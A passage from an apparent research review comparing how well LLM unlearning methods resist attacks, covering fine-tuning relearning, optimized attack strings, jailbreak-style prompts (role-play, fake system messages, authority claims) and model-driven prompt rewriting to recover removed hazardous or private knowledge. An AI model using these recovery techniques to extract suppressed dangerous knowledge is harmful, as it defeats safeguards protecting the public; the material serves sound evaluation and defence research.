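The ranking is very different when the attacker can only write prompts. RR, RepNoise, PB&J and GradDiff all stay within two points of their starting scores, while ELM rises by 14 points and RMU by eight. On these results, a developer who keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service would have good reason to choose RR over RMU. The prompt column may somewhat overstate how robust the methods are, because Che and colleagues normally report the mean result for the gradient-guided attacks, and a real attacker would keep the string that worked best.

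### Twelve methods in three families

Che and colleagues' list omits NPO and DPO, but Fan and colleagues include both. Among their plain methods, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO are divergence-driven, RMU and RR work on representations, and ELM, DPO and IDK+AP are rejection-based. The other four methods, NPO+SAM, RMU+LAT, TAR and NPO+IRM, have a built-in defence. IRM (invariant risk minimization) is an extra training constraint intended to keep the unlearning intact when someone later fine-tunes the model for another task.

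Each unlearning run lasted 125 steps of four examples. The researchers then attacked the resulting model by fine-tuning and by prompting, and also tested it with its weights stored in four bits. For in-domain relearning, they fine-tuned on the forget set for 100 steps of four examples. For out-of-domain fine-tuning, they ran 250 steps of 32 examples from ordinary tasks in GSM8K (school maths problems), SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of film reviews) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They generated the attack prompts with the enhanced version of GCG that Łucki and colleagues had used.

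Besides multiple-choice accuracy, Fan and colleagues report an entailment score. The model sees two worked examples of the answer format and then writes its answer to the test question. A separate language model, trained to recognize when one statement implies another, checks whether that answer implies the correct one. The score is the share of answers that pass this check. It helps identify models that can pick the right letter but can't produce an answer. The prompt still lists the four options, and the worked examples steer the model towards choosing one, so the test isn't fully open-ended.

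Before any attack, the representation-level family best combines forgetting with utility, followed by the rejection-based family and then the divergence-driven one. RMU, DPO and SimNPO lead their respective families. The divergence-driven methods forget the most by both measures but rank last because they lose so much general ability.

Attacks rearrange this order, and the new order depends on the attack. The table leaves out the four methods with built-in defences.

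| Family | Before attack, with utility | In-domain relearning | Out-of-domain fine-tuning | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation-level | Best | Weaker than divergence-driven | Generally stronger than divergence-driven | Generally vulnerable |
| Rejection-based | Middle | Weaker than divergence-driven | DPO is the strongest of the family | ELM fails, IDK+AP holds |
| Divergence-driven | Worst | Generally strongest | Generally weaker than representation-level | Stronger than representation-level |

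In-domain relearning was the stronger attack throughout, although the out-of-domain attack used twenty times as many examples. NPO looks better than RMU when the attacker fine-tunes on hazardous papers, but worse when the data is maths problems and film reviews. An evaluator who tries only one kind of fine-tuning could therefore rank the two methods either way.

Adding a defence generally helped under every attack. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR all held up better than plain methods in their families, and RMU+LAT was the only defended method without a consistent gain. NPO+IRM had an advantage in the out-of-domain test because Fan and colleagues used GSM8K as the extra task when they trained it, and GSM8K is also one of the three tasks in the attack. Its results on SST-2 and MNLI are a fairer measure of how well the defence transfers to tasks not used in its training.

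### Why the order reverses

RMU distorts the model's activations on hazardous text and leaves them mostly unchanged on other text. Fine-tuning on hazardous papers triggers this distortion at every step, so the training can correct it directly. Maths problems don't trigger it, so 250 steps of training on them may leave it largely in place.

NPO disrupts a model's answers more crudely than RMU does. Fan and colleagues looked at the scores that unlearned models give the letters A to D before choosing one. RMU had changed the ranking of the letters, so the correct one no longer came first. NPO had pushed all four scores close to zero, with hardly any difference between them, and the model gave its highest scores to meaningless tokens. In the paper's sample answers, the NPO model repeats the same piece of text. Training on almost any task with sensible answers would correct this, and training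 on SST-2 and MNLI specifically teaches a model to choose from a few fixed labels. If traces of the original ranking of the letters survived, accuracy could return along with the ability to choose.

This is a conjecture, but it fits where the reversal appears. Fan and colleagues give the example of NPO against RMU on multiple-choice accuracy. They write that the trend "can reverse", which is a weaker claim than a rule about whole families of methods, so GradDiff and RR may not swap ranks in the same way under every measure.

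### How much of the resistance is damage?

The divergence-driven methods lead under in-domain relearning and prompting, but this is less impressive because their models performed poorly on other tasks. NPO brought WMDP-Bio accuracy down to 0.28 and RMU to 0.27, so they forgot equally well by that measure. But the NPO model scored 0.46 on MMLU and the RMU model 0.60. Fan and colleagues describe the two as similar on multiple-choice tests of utility, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap, even though their average also includes TruthfulQA and a maths test. They agree that NPO is much worse on IFEval and GSM8K, the tasks that require writing.

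They suggest that the family resists optimized prompts because its models have become bad at generating text, which makes it harder for them to reveal anything. IDK+AP also fits this explanation, because it resists the prompts with almost no loss of forgetting and has markedly worse utility than DPO.

Unlearning virology shouldn't stop a model from following instructions or doing school arithmetic. If it does, the model's failure to answer a biology question after an attack is poor evidence that it has lost its knowledge of biology.

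Damage may not fully explain NPO's resistance. The five-text attack by Łucki and colleagues recovered less from a much less damaged NPO model than from RMU, and GradDiff's collapse under Che and colleagues' attacks shows that a ruined model can be easy to restore. Settling this would require attacking NPO and RMU at the same level of utility. Sondej and colleagues did impose an equal limit on disruption, but NPO reached their main limit before it had unlearned much. For now, NPO seems to gain more resistance to relearning at the expense of more general ability, but these experiments don't establish how much ability is lost for a given gain in resistance.

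### Where the two studies agree

ELM does badly in both comparisons. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering completely restores the knowledge ELM was meant to remove, and the best prompt raises ELM's accuracy more than any other method's. Fan and colleagues find that ELM has almost no resistance to optimized prompts.

Both also find little benefit from adding latent adversarial training to RMU. In Che and colleagues' table, RMU+LAT has a higher WMDP-Bio score than RMU before the attack, after the best prompt and after the best tampering attack. The robustness gaps are nearly identical, at 32 points against 31 under tampering, so the extra training didn't make RMU+LAT easier to attack. Its scores after the attacks are higher because it had forgotten less to begin with, though it is slightly better at conversation.

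TAR resists attacks in both studies, but in both it also weakens the model's ability to write. Fan and colleagues report that TAR scores markedly lower than RMU on tasks with written answers, in line with its MT-Bench score of 0.12.

The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent. Both teams used the same base model and the same kind of forget and retain data, and Fan and colleagues reused Che and colleagues' settings for the methods they did not tune separately. If those settings suit ELM poorly, ELM would look weak in both studies for the same reason. Showing that the method itself is weak would require testing it on a different base model with a new search for settings.

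### Where they differ

The results for GradDiff conflict. Fan and colleagues list it among the divergence-driven methods that generally withstand in-domain relearning better than RMU and RR. In Che and colleagues' table, it scores ten points worse than RMU after tampering and one point worse than RR.

Differences between the attacks may explain this. Fan and colleagues used one recipe for in-domain relearning, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. Che and colleagues report the worst result across all their tampering attacks, which include nine fine-tuning recipes with learning rates up to five times as high and text from three different sources. A method that withstands one recipe can still fail against another. GradDiff, for instance, could resist training on the hazardous papers but fail after training on harmless biology text. The unlearning may also have differed, since Fan and colleagues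 trained on 500 examples and Che and colleagues on up to 1,600. Either way, the claim that divergence-driven methods resist relearning depends mostly on NPO and SimNPO, which Che and colleagues did not test.

The two studies also disagree about which representation-level method is best before an attack. Che and colleagues put RR well ahead of RMU, with 0.96 against 0.84, while Fan and colleagues put RMU first. Here the arithmetic gives a fairly clear answer. RR and RMU both score 0.26 on WMDP-Bio, so the difference in unlearning score comes entirely from utility. With MT-Bench counting for half, the weighted difference in utility is

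$$\tfrac14(0.61-0.59)+\tfrac14(0.44-0.42)+\tfrac12(0.76-0.68)=0.005+0.005+0.04=0.05,$$

where the brackets hold the differences in MMLU, AGIEval and MT-Bench. Dividing by 0.45, the distance from the original model's accuracy to chance, gives 0.11, which matches the published difference apart from rounding. Four fifths of RR's advantage is therefore its MT-Bench score. Fan and colleagues don't use MT-Bench. They measure written answers with IFEval and GSM8K and add the entailment score on the forgetting side, so a different winner is no great surprise.

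In Che and colleagues' results, RMU has the stronger case for first place under tampering, whichever utility test one prefers. But its lead among the usable models depends on which methods were compared. Che and colleagues' table does not include NPO+SAM or NPO+IRM, which did well in Fan and colleagues' tests. Those tests, in turn, did not include anything like the single fine-tuning step on harmless biology, which falls between Fan and colleagues' two fine-tuning attacks. Harmless biology is much closer to the forget set than maths problems are, but a provider screening for dangerous papers would let it through.

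## Which methods resist fine-tuning that restores the knowledge?

In Che and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning undid more unlearning than any other attack, often with text that contained none of the answers. How fine-tuning on such text restores a fact also helps explain why some methods resist it better than others.

### How training restores a fact that the text does not contain

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on a question $x$ with answer $y$, and an evaluator then asks an unrelated question $x'$ with answer $y'$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $y'$ by approximately

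$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This dot product is large when the same change to the weights makes both answers more likely. It would normally be small for two unrelated facts, but unlearning can make it larger if it suppresses both in the same way, for example by distorting the activations at one layer. A step that weakens the suppression of $y$ then also weakens the suppression of $y'$, and the model can produce the right answer again if its weights still favour it. In a model that never learned the fact behind $y'$, the same step might teach the format of an answer, but it wouldn't favour the correct answer over others in that format.

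Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in a toy experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorize lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely to follow "Anthony" even though it appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning text. When the original data had contained the pair seven times, 17 fine-tuning steps restored it for all 100 test prompts. The rate was 23% with three occurrences and zero with one. The researchers' explanation is that the forget loss lowers the probability of each word but leaves the association between the words in place.

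Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the shared suppression in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They split the activations on forget text into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few leading directions carry most of the variation, and most forget examples share them. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified model of training, the share reversed along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is

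$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. An attack that reverses 95% of the change along a leading direction would reverse only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the attacker's text has the same leading directions as the forget set, which is more plausible for other facts from the same dataset than for film reviews.

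*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also attributes recovery to coupling between related texts, but it covers only knowledge that a model learned through fine-tuning. Nobody has a comparable theory for facts learned in pretraining.

### Facts the attacker never sees

Deeb and Roger ran the original test of this kind, in which the attacker fine-tunes on some facts and the evaluator tests the model on others. They used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B knew from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates and questions that test a skill removed. They unlearned each set with GradDiff, RMU or training on wrong answers. The unlearning text was prose and the attack used multiple-choice questions, so the attacker did not benefit from a matching format.

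Accuracy still returned close to its original level for all three methods. Later papers cite the recovery rate of at least 88% from these runs.

Every method did so badly that the test gives no useful ranking for pretraining facts. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the dates of events until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, accuracy on the dates it was meant to remove was still high after the attack.

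They also checked that the attack can recover facts they knew were still in the model. They trained the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, froze those layers, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the attack can work even when unlearning hides only some of the birthdays.

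GradDiff and training on wrong answers resisted the attack only on the inserted birthdays. An earlier version of that dataset accidentally contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays, and with that version the attack recovered the information despite either method. Because removing a few duplicates reversed the finding, it is a weak basis for ranking methods.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the attack raised RMU's accuracy from 28.7% to 54.6%, while the original model scored 57.6% before any attack. MLP Breaking, a representation-level method that turns the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks at right angles to the original ones, rose from 27.3% to 55.8%. On the biology questions, RMU recovered only 62% of the accuracy it had lost, ending at 49.8%. However, that model's MMLU score had fallen from 65.1% to 45.5%,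 so the extra resistance came with a large loss of general ability.

### Related text that anyone can find

An attacker may not have any of the unlearned facts, so Hu and colleagues tested benign relearning, an attack that uses public information. They found public articles related to 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, checking that none directly answered a test question. After fine-tuning on these paragraphs, the unlearned models answered 70 questions without seeing the answer options. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

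The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. In the runs that used LoRA for unlearning, gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67, GradDiff to 1.09 and NPO to 1. Fine-tuning then raised the scores to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08, which recovered 83% to 85% of the lost score. Part of the rise may come from restored fluency, because gibberish gets the lowest grade even if the model retains the knowledge.

Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy but could not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content. Their attack worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered. Someone with the weights can try every layer, but a customer of a fine-tuning service usually can't choose which layers to train.

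They also warn that unlearning through LoRA is especially easy to reverse, which would help explain the poor results of GradDiff, ELM and RR in Che and colleagues' table. But their own scores don't clearly support the warning. The score of a gradient-ascent model that they unlearned by changing all the weights rose from 1.27 to 6.2, more than the LoRA version's did.

### Wording may matter more than topic

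Several of the same researchers later built BLUR, a benchmark that sorts fine-tuning texts by how close their topic is to the forgotten material. They found that fine-tuning on closer texts recovered more of that material.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with that comparison. BLUR trained for one pass over each text set, so larger sets produced more updates. It also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery can peak earlier. They gave every set the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, which removed most of the advantage of text on closer topics. In the Harry Potter trivia tests, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored knowledge about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

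They then separated topic from wording on TOFU, using a Llama-2-7b model that had unlearned ten invented authors. The test questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One fine-tuning set asked other things about the same authors, and some of its answers even contained the missing name next to the birthplace. Another set asked for full names in the same phrasing, but about different authors. To measure the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$, they used

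$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set with the same topic.

In one series of runs, the same-wording set brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps and 80% after 23, while the same-topic set brought back none in 47 steps. A model never trained on the ten authors produced no names after either attack, so neither set taught the answers. These percentages come from only about ten names, but Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern under three unlearning methods and on a second model.

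Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases in an answer. A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of that phrase more than the probability of the name. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on other authors' names makes the phrase likely again, so the model goes on to give the name it was trained to forget.

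In this test, models trained to refuse with IDK or DPO recovered almost all the names within a few steps, while models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO consistently recovered less. This may be because refusal is a learned response to a type of question, so training on any direct answer to that type of question would weaken it. SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions away from the original's on forget data and keeps them close on retain data, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but the same-wording attack completely restored the names.

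It is less clear whether this extends to hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues replaced the key terms in a biochemistry paper from WMDP's forget set with unrelated words and still recovered nearly all the forgotten information. But the altered text kept the sentence structure and some enzyme names, so topic and wording were not fully separated. Measuring similarity by character edits also counts shared vocabulary as similar syntax. The toy experiment by Hu and colleagues is consistent with Yoon's result, since Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in only 9% of cases, no more than gibberish did.

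### Paraphrasing the forget set first

If unlearning suppresses stock phrases because the forget questions all look alike, varying the questions should make it suppress the names instead. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in a different form and used the results as the forget set, which reduced the average similarity between the attacker's questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, the same-wording attack recovered no names. Supplying the opening of the answer no longer worked either, which is better evidence that unlearning had suppressed the names themselves.

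Paraphrasing also reduced the damage, because the model needed fewer steps to forget. Average performance on TOFU's retain set was 0.31 with paraphrases and 0.16 with the original questions. Both scores are low, so the model still lost much of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B, a smaller open model, worked almost as well as GPT-4o's.

The attacker in these tests kept using the old phrasing, which by design no longer resembled the forget set. An attacker who knew about the defence could fine-tune on varied questions too. The benefit may also be smaller for WMDP, whose forget set consists of research papers and so has no single question template to vary.

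### Private facts

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 methods and variants on personal details from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the emails and on news articles, then unlearned 20% of the personal data. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on 50 examples for three or ten passes. The table gives results for the unlearned records. The last column measures answers to ordinary questions about news.

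| Model | Details revealed before attack | After fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the private data | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| GradDiff | 0.2% | 53.1% | 27.6 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| IDK | 16.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 |

RMU scores within about five points of the model that was never trained on the data. That model's 13% probably comes from guessing, since company email addresses can often be worked out from a person's name. A weaker attack can't explain RMU's lead over NPO, because RMU was tested with ten passes of fine-tuning and NPO with only three.

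But RMU lost more than two thirds of its score on news questions. DPO lost nearly as much, and fine-tuning still restored all the knowledge it had suppressed, so poor answers to ordinary questions don't alone protect a model. But the two methods may do different kinds of damage. The DPO model may only have been refusing harmless questions, a habit that fine-tuning easily removes, whereas RMU corrupts the activations that the rest of the network depends on.

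Unlearning the developer's 20% sample of private records affected the other private records almost equally. After GradDiff and the attack, the model revealed 53.1% of the unlearned details and 53.3% of those the developer had left alone. With gradient ascent, the model forgot a record more when its gradient was more similar to those of the unlearned records, a strong correlation ($r=0.73$), but forgetting was unrelated to who emailed whom. All the test questions follow a single template, so these results fit Yoon and colleagues' idea that unlearning suppresses a form of answer.

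Refusal training, which had come last on the emails, did not come last when Chen, Wang and colleagues used birthplaces and birth dates from TOFU. After the attack, the model trained with NPO revealed 38.1% of the unlearned details, compared with 32.1% for DPO, 27.4% for IDK, 26.2% for gradient ascent and 41.8% for the original model. With only about 85 questions, the smaller differences could be noise.

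### NPO and RMU at equal utility

NPO's earlier advantage over RMU was hard to interpret because the NPO models had lost more general ability. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on retain data, forget data or both. The table reports extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can reproduce exactly when given the answer's beginning, so lower is better.

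| Model | Utility before attack | Before attack | Retain data | Forget data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the authors | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| GradDiff | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

Before the attack, the NPO and RMU models have the same utility, and the RMU model has forgotten slightly more. They remain close after fine-tuning on either kind of data alone, but after fine-tuning on both, the RMU model recovers far more than the NPO model. The model trained without the authors barely improves under the same attack, so most of this recovery must come from knowledge that RMU did not remove. It is unclear why combining the data works so much better than using either kind alone. On the smaller 1B model, RMU also recovers more than NPO under all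 three attacks, but NPO has lower utility there.

This is the strongest evidence that NPO can resist relearning better than RMU without damaging the model more. But the evidence is about inserted facts, and Deeb and Roger's results show that these can behave differently from knowledge learned in pretraining.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning on retain data can be a weaker attack. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input activation, so text that leaves that input at zero cannot change the weight. An edit therefore survives this attack if it changes only weights whose inputs are active on the forget data but not on the retain data. RMU's edits did not meet this condition on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Fine-tuning an RMU-edited Qwen2.5-14B on retain data alone raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 55.2%, compared with 58.3% for the original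 model.

Two other recent comparisons disagree about SimNPO. In all three settings where *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports relearning scores, models unlearned with NPO recover the least knowledge, followed by GradDiff, RMU and SimNPO. In two of those settings, SimNPO had also forgotten much less than the others before the attack, which probably explains why it ranks last there. *LACUNA* (2026), which uses synthetic personal records, finds SimNPO the most resistant of the standard methods it compares. A good result for NPO therefore can't be assumed to hold for SimNPO, which is a variant of it.

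### The order under each kind of text

| Fine-tuning data | Order, most resistant first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data, alone or with retain data | NPO usually ahead of RMU; refusal training often weak | Moderate, but *PrivUn* strongly favours RMU |
| Other unlearned facts from pretraining | No clear order, as nearly everything returns | Good for GradDiff and RMU |
| Related public text without the answers | No difference between gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO | One study with written answers |
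| Same wording, different subjects | Gradient ascent and NPO ahead of IDK and DPO | One study, about ten names |
| Retain data or unrelated tasks | RMU and NPO close, or RMU ahead | Mixed |

GradDiff does not share NPO's lead on forget data. In Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' 3B tests, it was behind RMU unless the attacker used both kinds of data. *PrivUn* found RMU far ahead of NPO, but its RMU model could hardly answer ordinary questions. RMU also did better than NPO when Fan and colleagues trained on unrelated tasks such as maths problems, but NPO was slightly ahead in the TOFU tests that used retain data. These last two findings need not conflict, because TOFU's retain data are questions about other invented authors in the same style, which are much closer to the forget set than maths problems are.

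Refusal training has failed most consistently, although it did better than NPO on TOFU's birth details and better than RMU in the five-text attack by Łucki and colleagues. For knowledge from pretraining, the kind that matters for hazardous biology, the differences between methods are mostly small compared with how much the attacks recover.

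## Which methods hold up when the attacker can only write prompts?

Fine-tuning an unlearned model requires either its weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Most users have neither and can only write prompts, so prompts are the main threat to a closed model.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, made an early attempt to measure that threat. They ran eight tests on one model, "Who's Harry Potter", which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made the year before by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Harry Potter text with generic words in place of names and other distinctive details. Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a score called Familiarity, for which GPT-4 reads how a model continues a Harry Potter passage and grades the continuation from 0 to 3:

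$$F=\frac{n_3+0.2\,n_2}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of continuations. A continuation gets a 3 if it contains a detail unique to the books that was not in the prompt, and a 2 if the detail fits the genre but is not unique to the books. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original model's score of about 0.39.

Two ready-made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) raised the unlearned model's score modestly. The opening lines of the first book and plot summaries written to leave out the answers also raised it.

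Ordinary trivia questions, 1,239 of them written by GPT-4, revealed more. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original when it had to write short answers. When it only had to choose between two options, which requires no Harry Potter vocabulary, most of the gap between the models disappeared. Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity overstated how well the method worked, because a high score requires that vocabulary and the training had taught the model to avoid it.

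The small gains from jailbreaks also reflect how little the attackers tried. Lynch and colleagues used two fixed prompts and took one short reply to each. Later attackers try thousands of prompts, score the replies and build on the best ones. If a single attempt gets the answer with probability $p$, then $K$ independent attempts get it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt has a success probability of $p=0.001$, a single attempt almost always fails, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds. More attempts also make a model that is only guessing more likely to give a correct answer, so success rates from large searches need to be compared with those of a model that never had the knowledge.

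Large relative gains can mislead too. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that simple prompting raised accuracy by up to 1,750% in tests of RMU and an older method, LLMU. A 1,750% rise multiplies the score by 18.5, so the starting accuracy in that case was at most 5.4%. If the questions had four options, that is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and part of the gain may have come from prompting the model to name any option.

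### Strings found by optimization

The most effective methods of searching for a string to add to the question use gradients, so the attacker needs the weights of the target model or a similar one. A string is better evidence that knowledge survived if it also works on questions that weren't used in the search. However, Feng and colleagues showed that a prefix can raise scores even on a model that has not undergone unlearning.

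Che and colleagues tested attack strings that each had to work for every question. These strings recovered the most unlearned knowledge from models treated with ELM and RMU, and very little from those treated with RR, RepNoise, PB&J or GradDiff. Fan and colleagues also found ELM weak, but they found IDK+AP resistant.

### A second model rewrites the question

An attacker without gradients can use another language model to search for prompts that reveal the answer. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain question and has Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write 1,500 variants of it. The unlearned model replies to each one. For open questions, a judge model scores how much of the answer each reply reveals, and for multiple-choice questions the score is the probability of the correct option. The 20 best variants go into a second round, in which the attacking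 model writes 80 variants of each. The search stops at the first success or after five rounds, with at most 4,220 prompts per question.

The attacking model is given the correct answer throughout the search, so the method is more useful to an auditor than to someone trying to extract an answer they don't know.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered, out of 100 from WMDP-Bio and 400 from TOFU. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions, but with the answer to be forgotten made less likely. AltPO trains a model to prefer a plausible false answer to the true one. A dash means Rybak and colleagues report no result.

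| Method | WMDP-Bio, plain | WMDP-Bio, rewritten | TOFU, plain | TOFU, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 21 | 31 | 0 | 8.25 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 33 | 2 | 60 |
| NPO | 25 | 60 | 4.75 | 36.25 |
| DPO with refusals | 28 | 69 | 0 | 22 |
| UNDIAL | 26 | 85 | – | – |
| IDK | 32 | 93 | 0.5 | 22 |
| RMU | – | – | 0.25 | 16.5 |
| AltPO | – | – | 1.5 | 30 |

GradDiff resists prompt attacks best on both benchmarks. SimNPO is nearly as good on WMDP-Bio but the worst on TOFU, where NPO does much better. The target models also differ in size, with eight billion parameters for WMDP-Bio and one billion for TOFU, so the type of knowledge may not be the only reason SimNPO and NPO swap places.

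Much of SimNPO's failure on TOFU didn't require clever rewriting. A simpler attack that drew 1,000 replies, with no feedback between them, got 45.25% of the answers. The same attack got only 4.75% from refusal-trained DPO, so rewriting accounts for most of the 22%. We would expect this if the refusal depends on how the question looks.

The IDK result is hard to interpret because Rybak and colleagues label the method IDK with plain training in their table but "IDK, AP" in the text. If the text is right, the weakest of the six methods here is the one that resisted Fan and colleagues' optimized prompts.

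The WMDP-Bio results have a more serious problem, because an attack succeeds as soon as one rewrite makes the correct letter the most likely of the four. If a model had no relevant knowledge and picked a letter at random for each rewrite, ten rewrites would produce the correct letter at least once for 94% of the questions. Real rewrites are less random, but the search allows thousands. Rybak and colleagues also instruct the attacking model to argue against the strongest wrong option and to add words specific to the right one. One of their published successes is a different question from the original. A success rate of 93% could therefore mean that the model still had the knowledge, or that it inferred the answers from hints in the rewritten questions.

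*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a measure that is less open to this objection. Its Max-JB score is the highest accuracy across several jailbreaking methods. A model without the knowledge would score about 25% under each method, so the highest of a few such scores should still be close to 25%.

The TOFU results are more convincing. The model has to write the answer, the judge demands the full name or a close paraphrase, and the instructions forbid the attacking model to include the answer in its prompt. It doesn't always obey. In a worked example about an author's childhood, the first rewrite contains the city that the unlearned model was supposed to name. (The unlearned model had in fact already named the city in reply to the plain question, and the strict judge had not counted it, so the "plain" column is probably somewhat too low.)

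Some of the recovered answers are also easy to guess. In the published example of a successful attack on GradDiff, the recovered answer is that a novelist with an Indian name sets his books in South Asia. A model trained on TOFU without the forgotten authors might well produce the same answer. Attacking such a model would show how many of the successes are guesses, but Rybak and colleagues don't report that control.

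### Forty questions about two authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) build on this attack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all of TOFU and unlearned two of its 200 authors with each of four methods. They asked the 40 questions about those authors in eight styles, using a second model to write the prompts and revise those that failed. A judge model fine-tuned on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

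| Style of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Claim of authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Fake system message | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct request | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Hypothetical | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
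| Structured reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |

The unprotected model averaged 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning achieved very little. NPO did best, but its lead over SimNPO and AltPO is too small to be meaningful. With 40 questions, a 75% success rate in one row has a standard error of nearly seven points, and averaging the eight rows reduces that error less than it would if each row used different questions. RMU's disadvantage is larger and comes mostly from multiple choice, structured reasoning and text completion, where it is 22.5 points behind NPO on each. Over the other five styles, the average difference is five points.

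Direct requests worked as often as role-play, 80% of the time on average. Since a direct request is close to an ordinary question, these models may have revealed a lot before anyone attacked them. Gupta and colleagues don't give the same judge's success rate for the plain English questions, which would show how much the attack added. The style labels are also imprecise. One of the published "multiple choice" prompts offers no choices, presumably because repeated rewriting had removed them.

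### Where the judge draws the line

A threshold of 0.2 is low. Rybak and colleagues' judge did not count replies scoring around 0.8 as leaks, because they showed traces of the answer but were ambiguous. The two judges use different scales, but the difference in thresholds alone could explain much of the gap between NPO's 36% in one study and 73% in the other.

To check their judge, Gupta and colleagues had one person grade ten replies without seeing the scores. The person and the judge agreed on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. The third was a correct answer that scored 0.190, just too low for the judge to count it as a leak. These errors partly cancel, so the totals are close: the judge counted seven leaks and the person six. But ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

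The judge can reward familiar phrasing even when the facts are wrong. In one example, the correct answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The SimNPO model replied that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. Both occupations are wrong, but the reply repeats 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the same order. Gupta and colleagues also validate the judge by its strong correlation ($r=0.924$) with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L would reward this reply for the same reason, so the correlation can't rule out that both measures reward familiar phrasing rather than knowledge.

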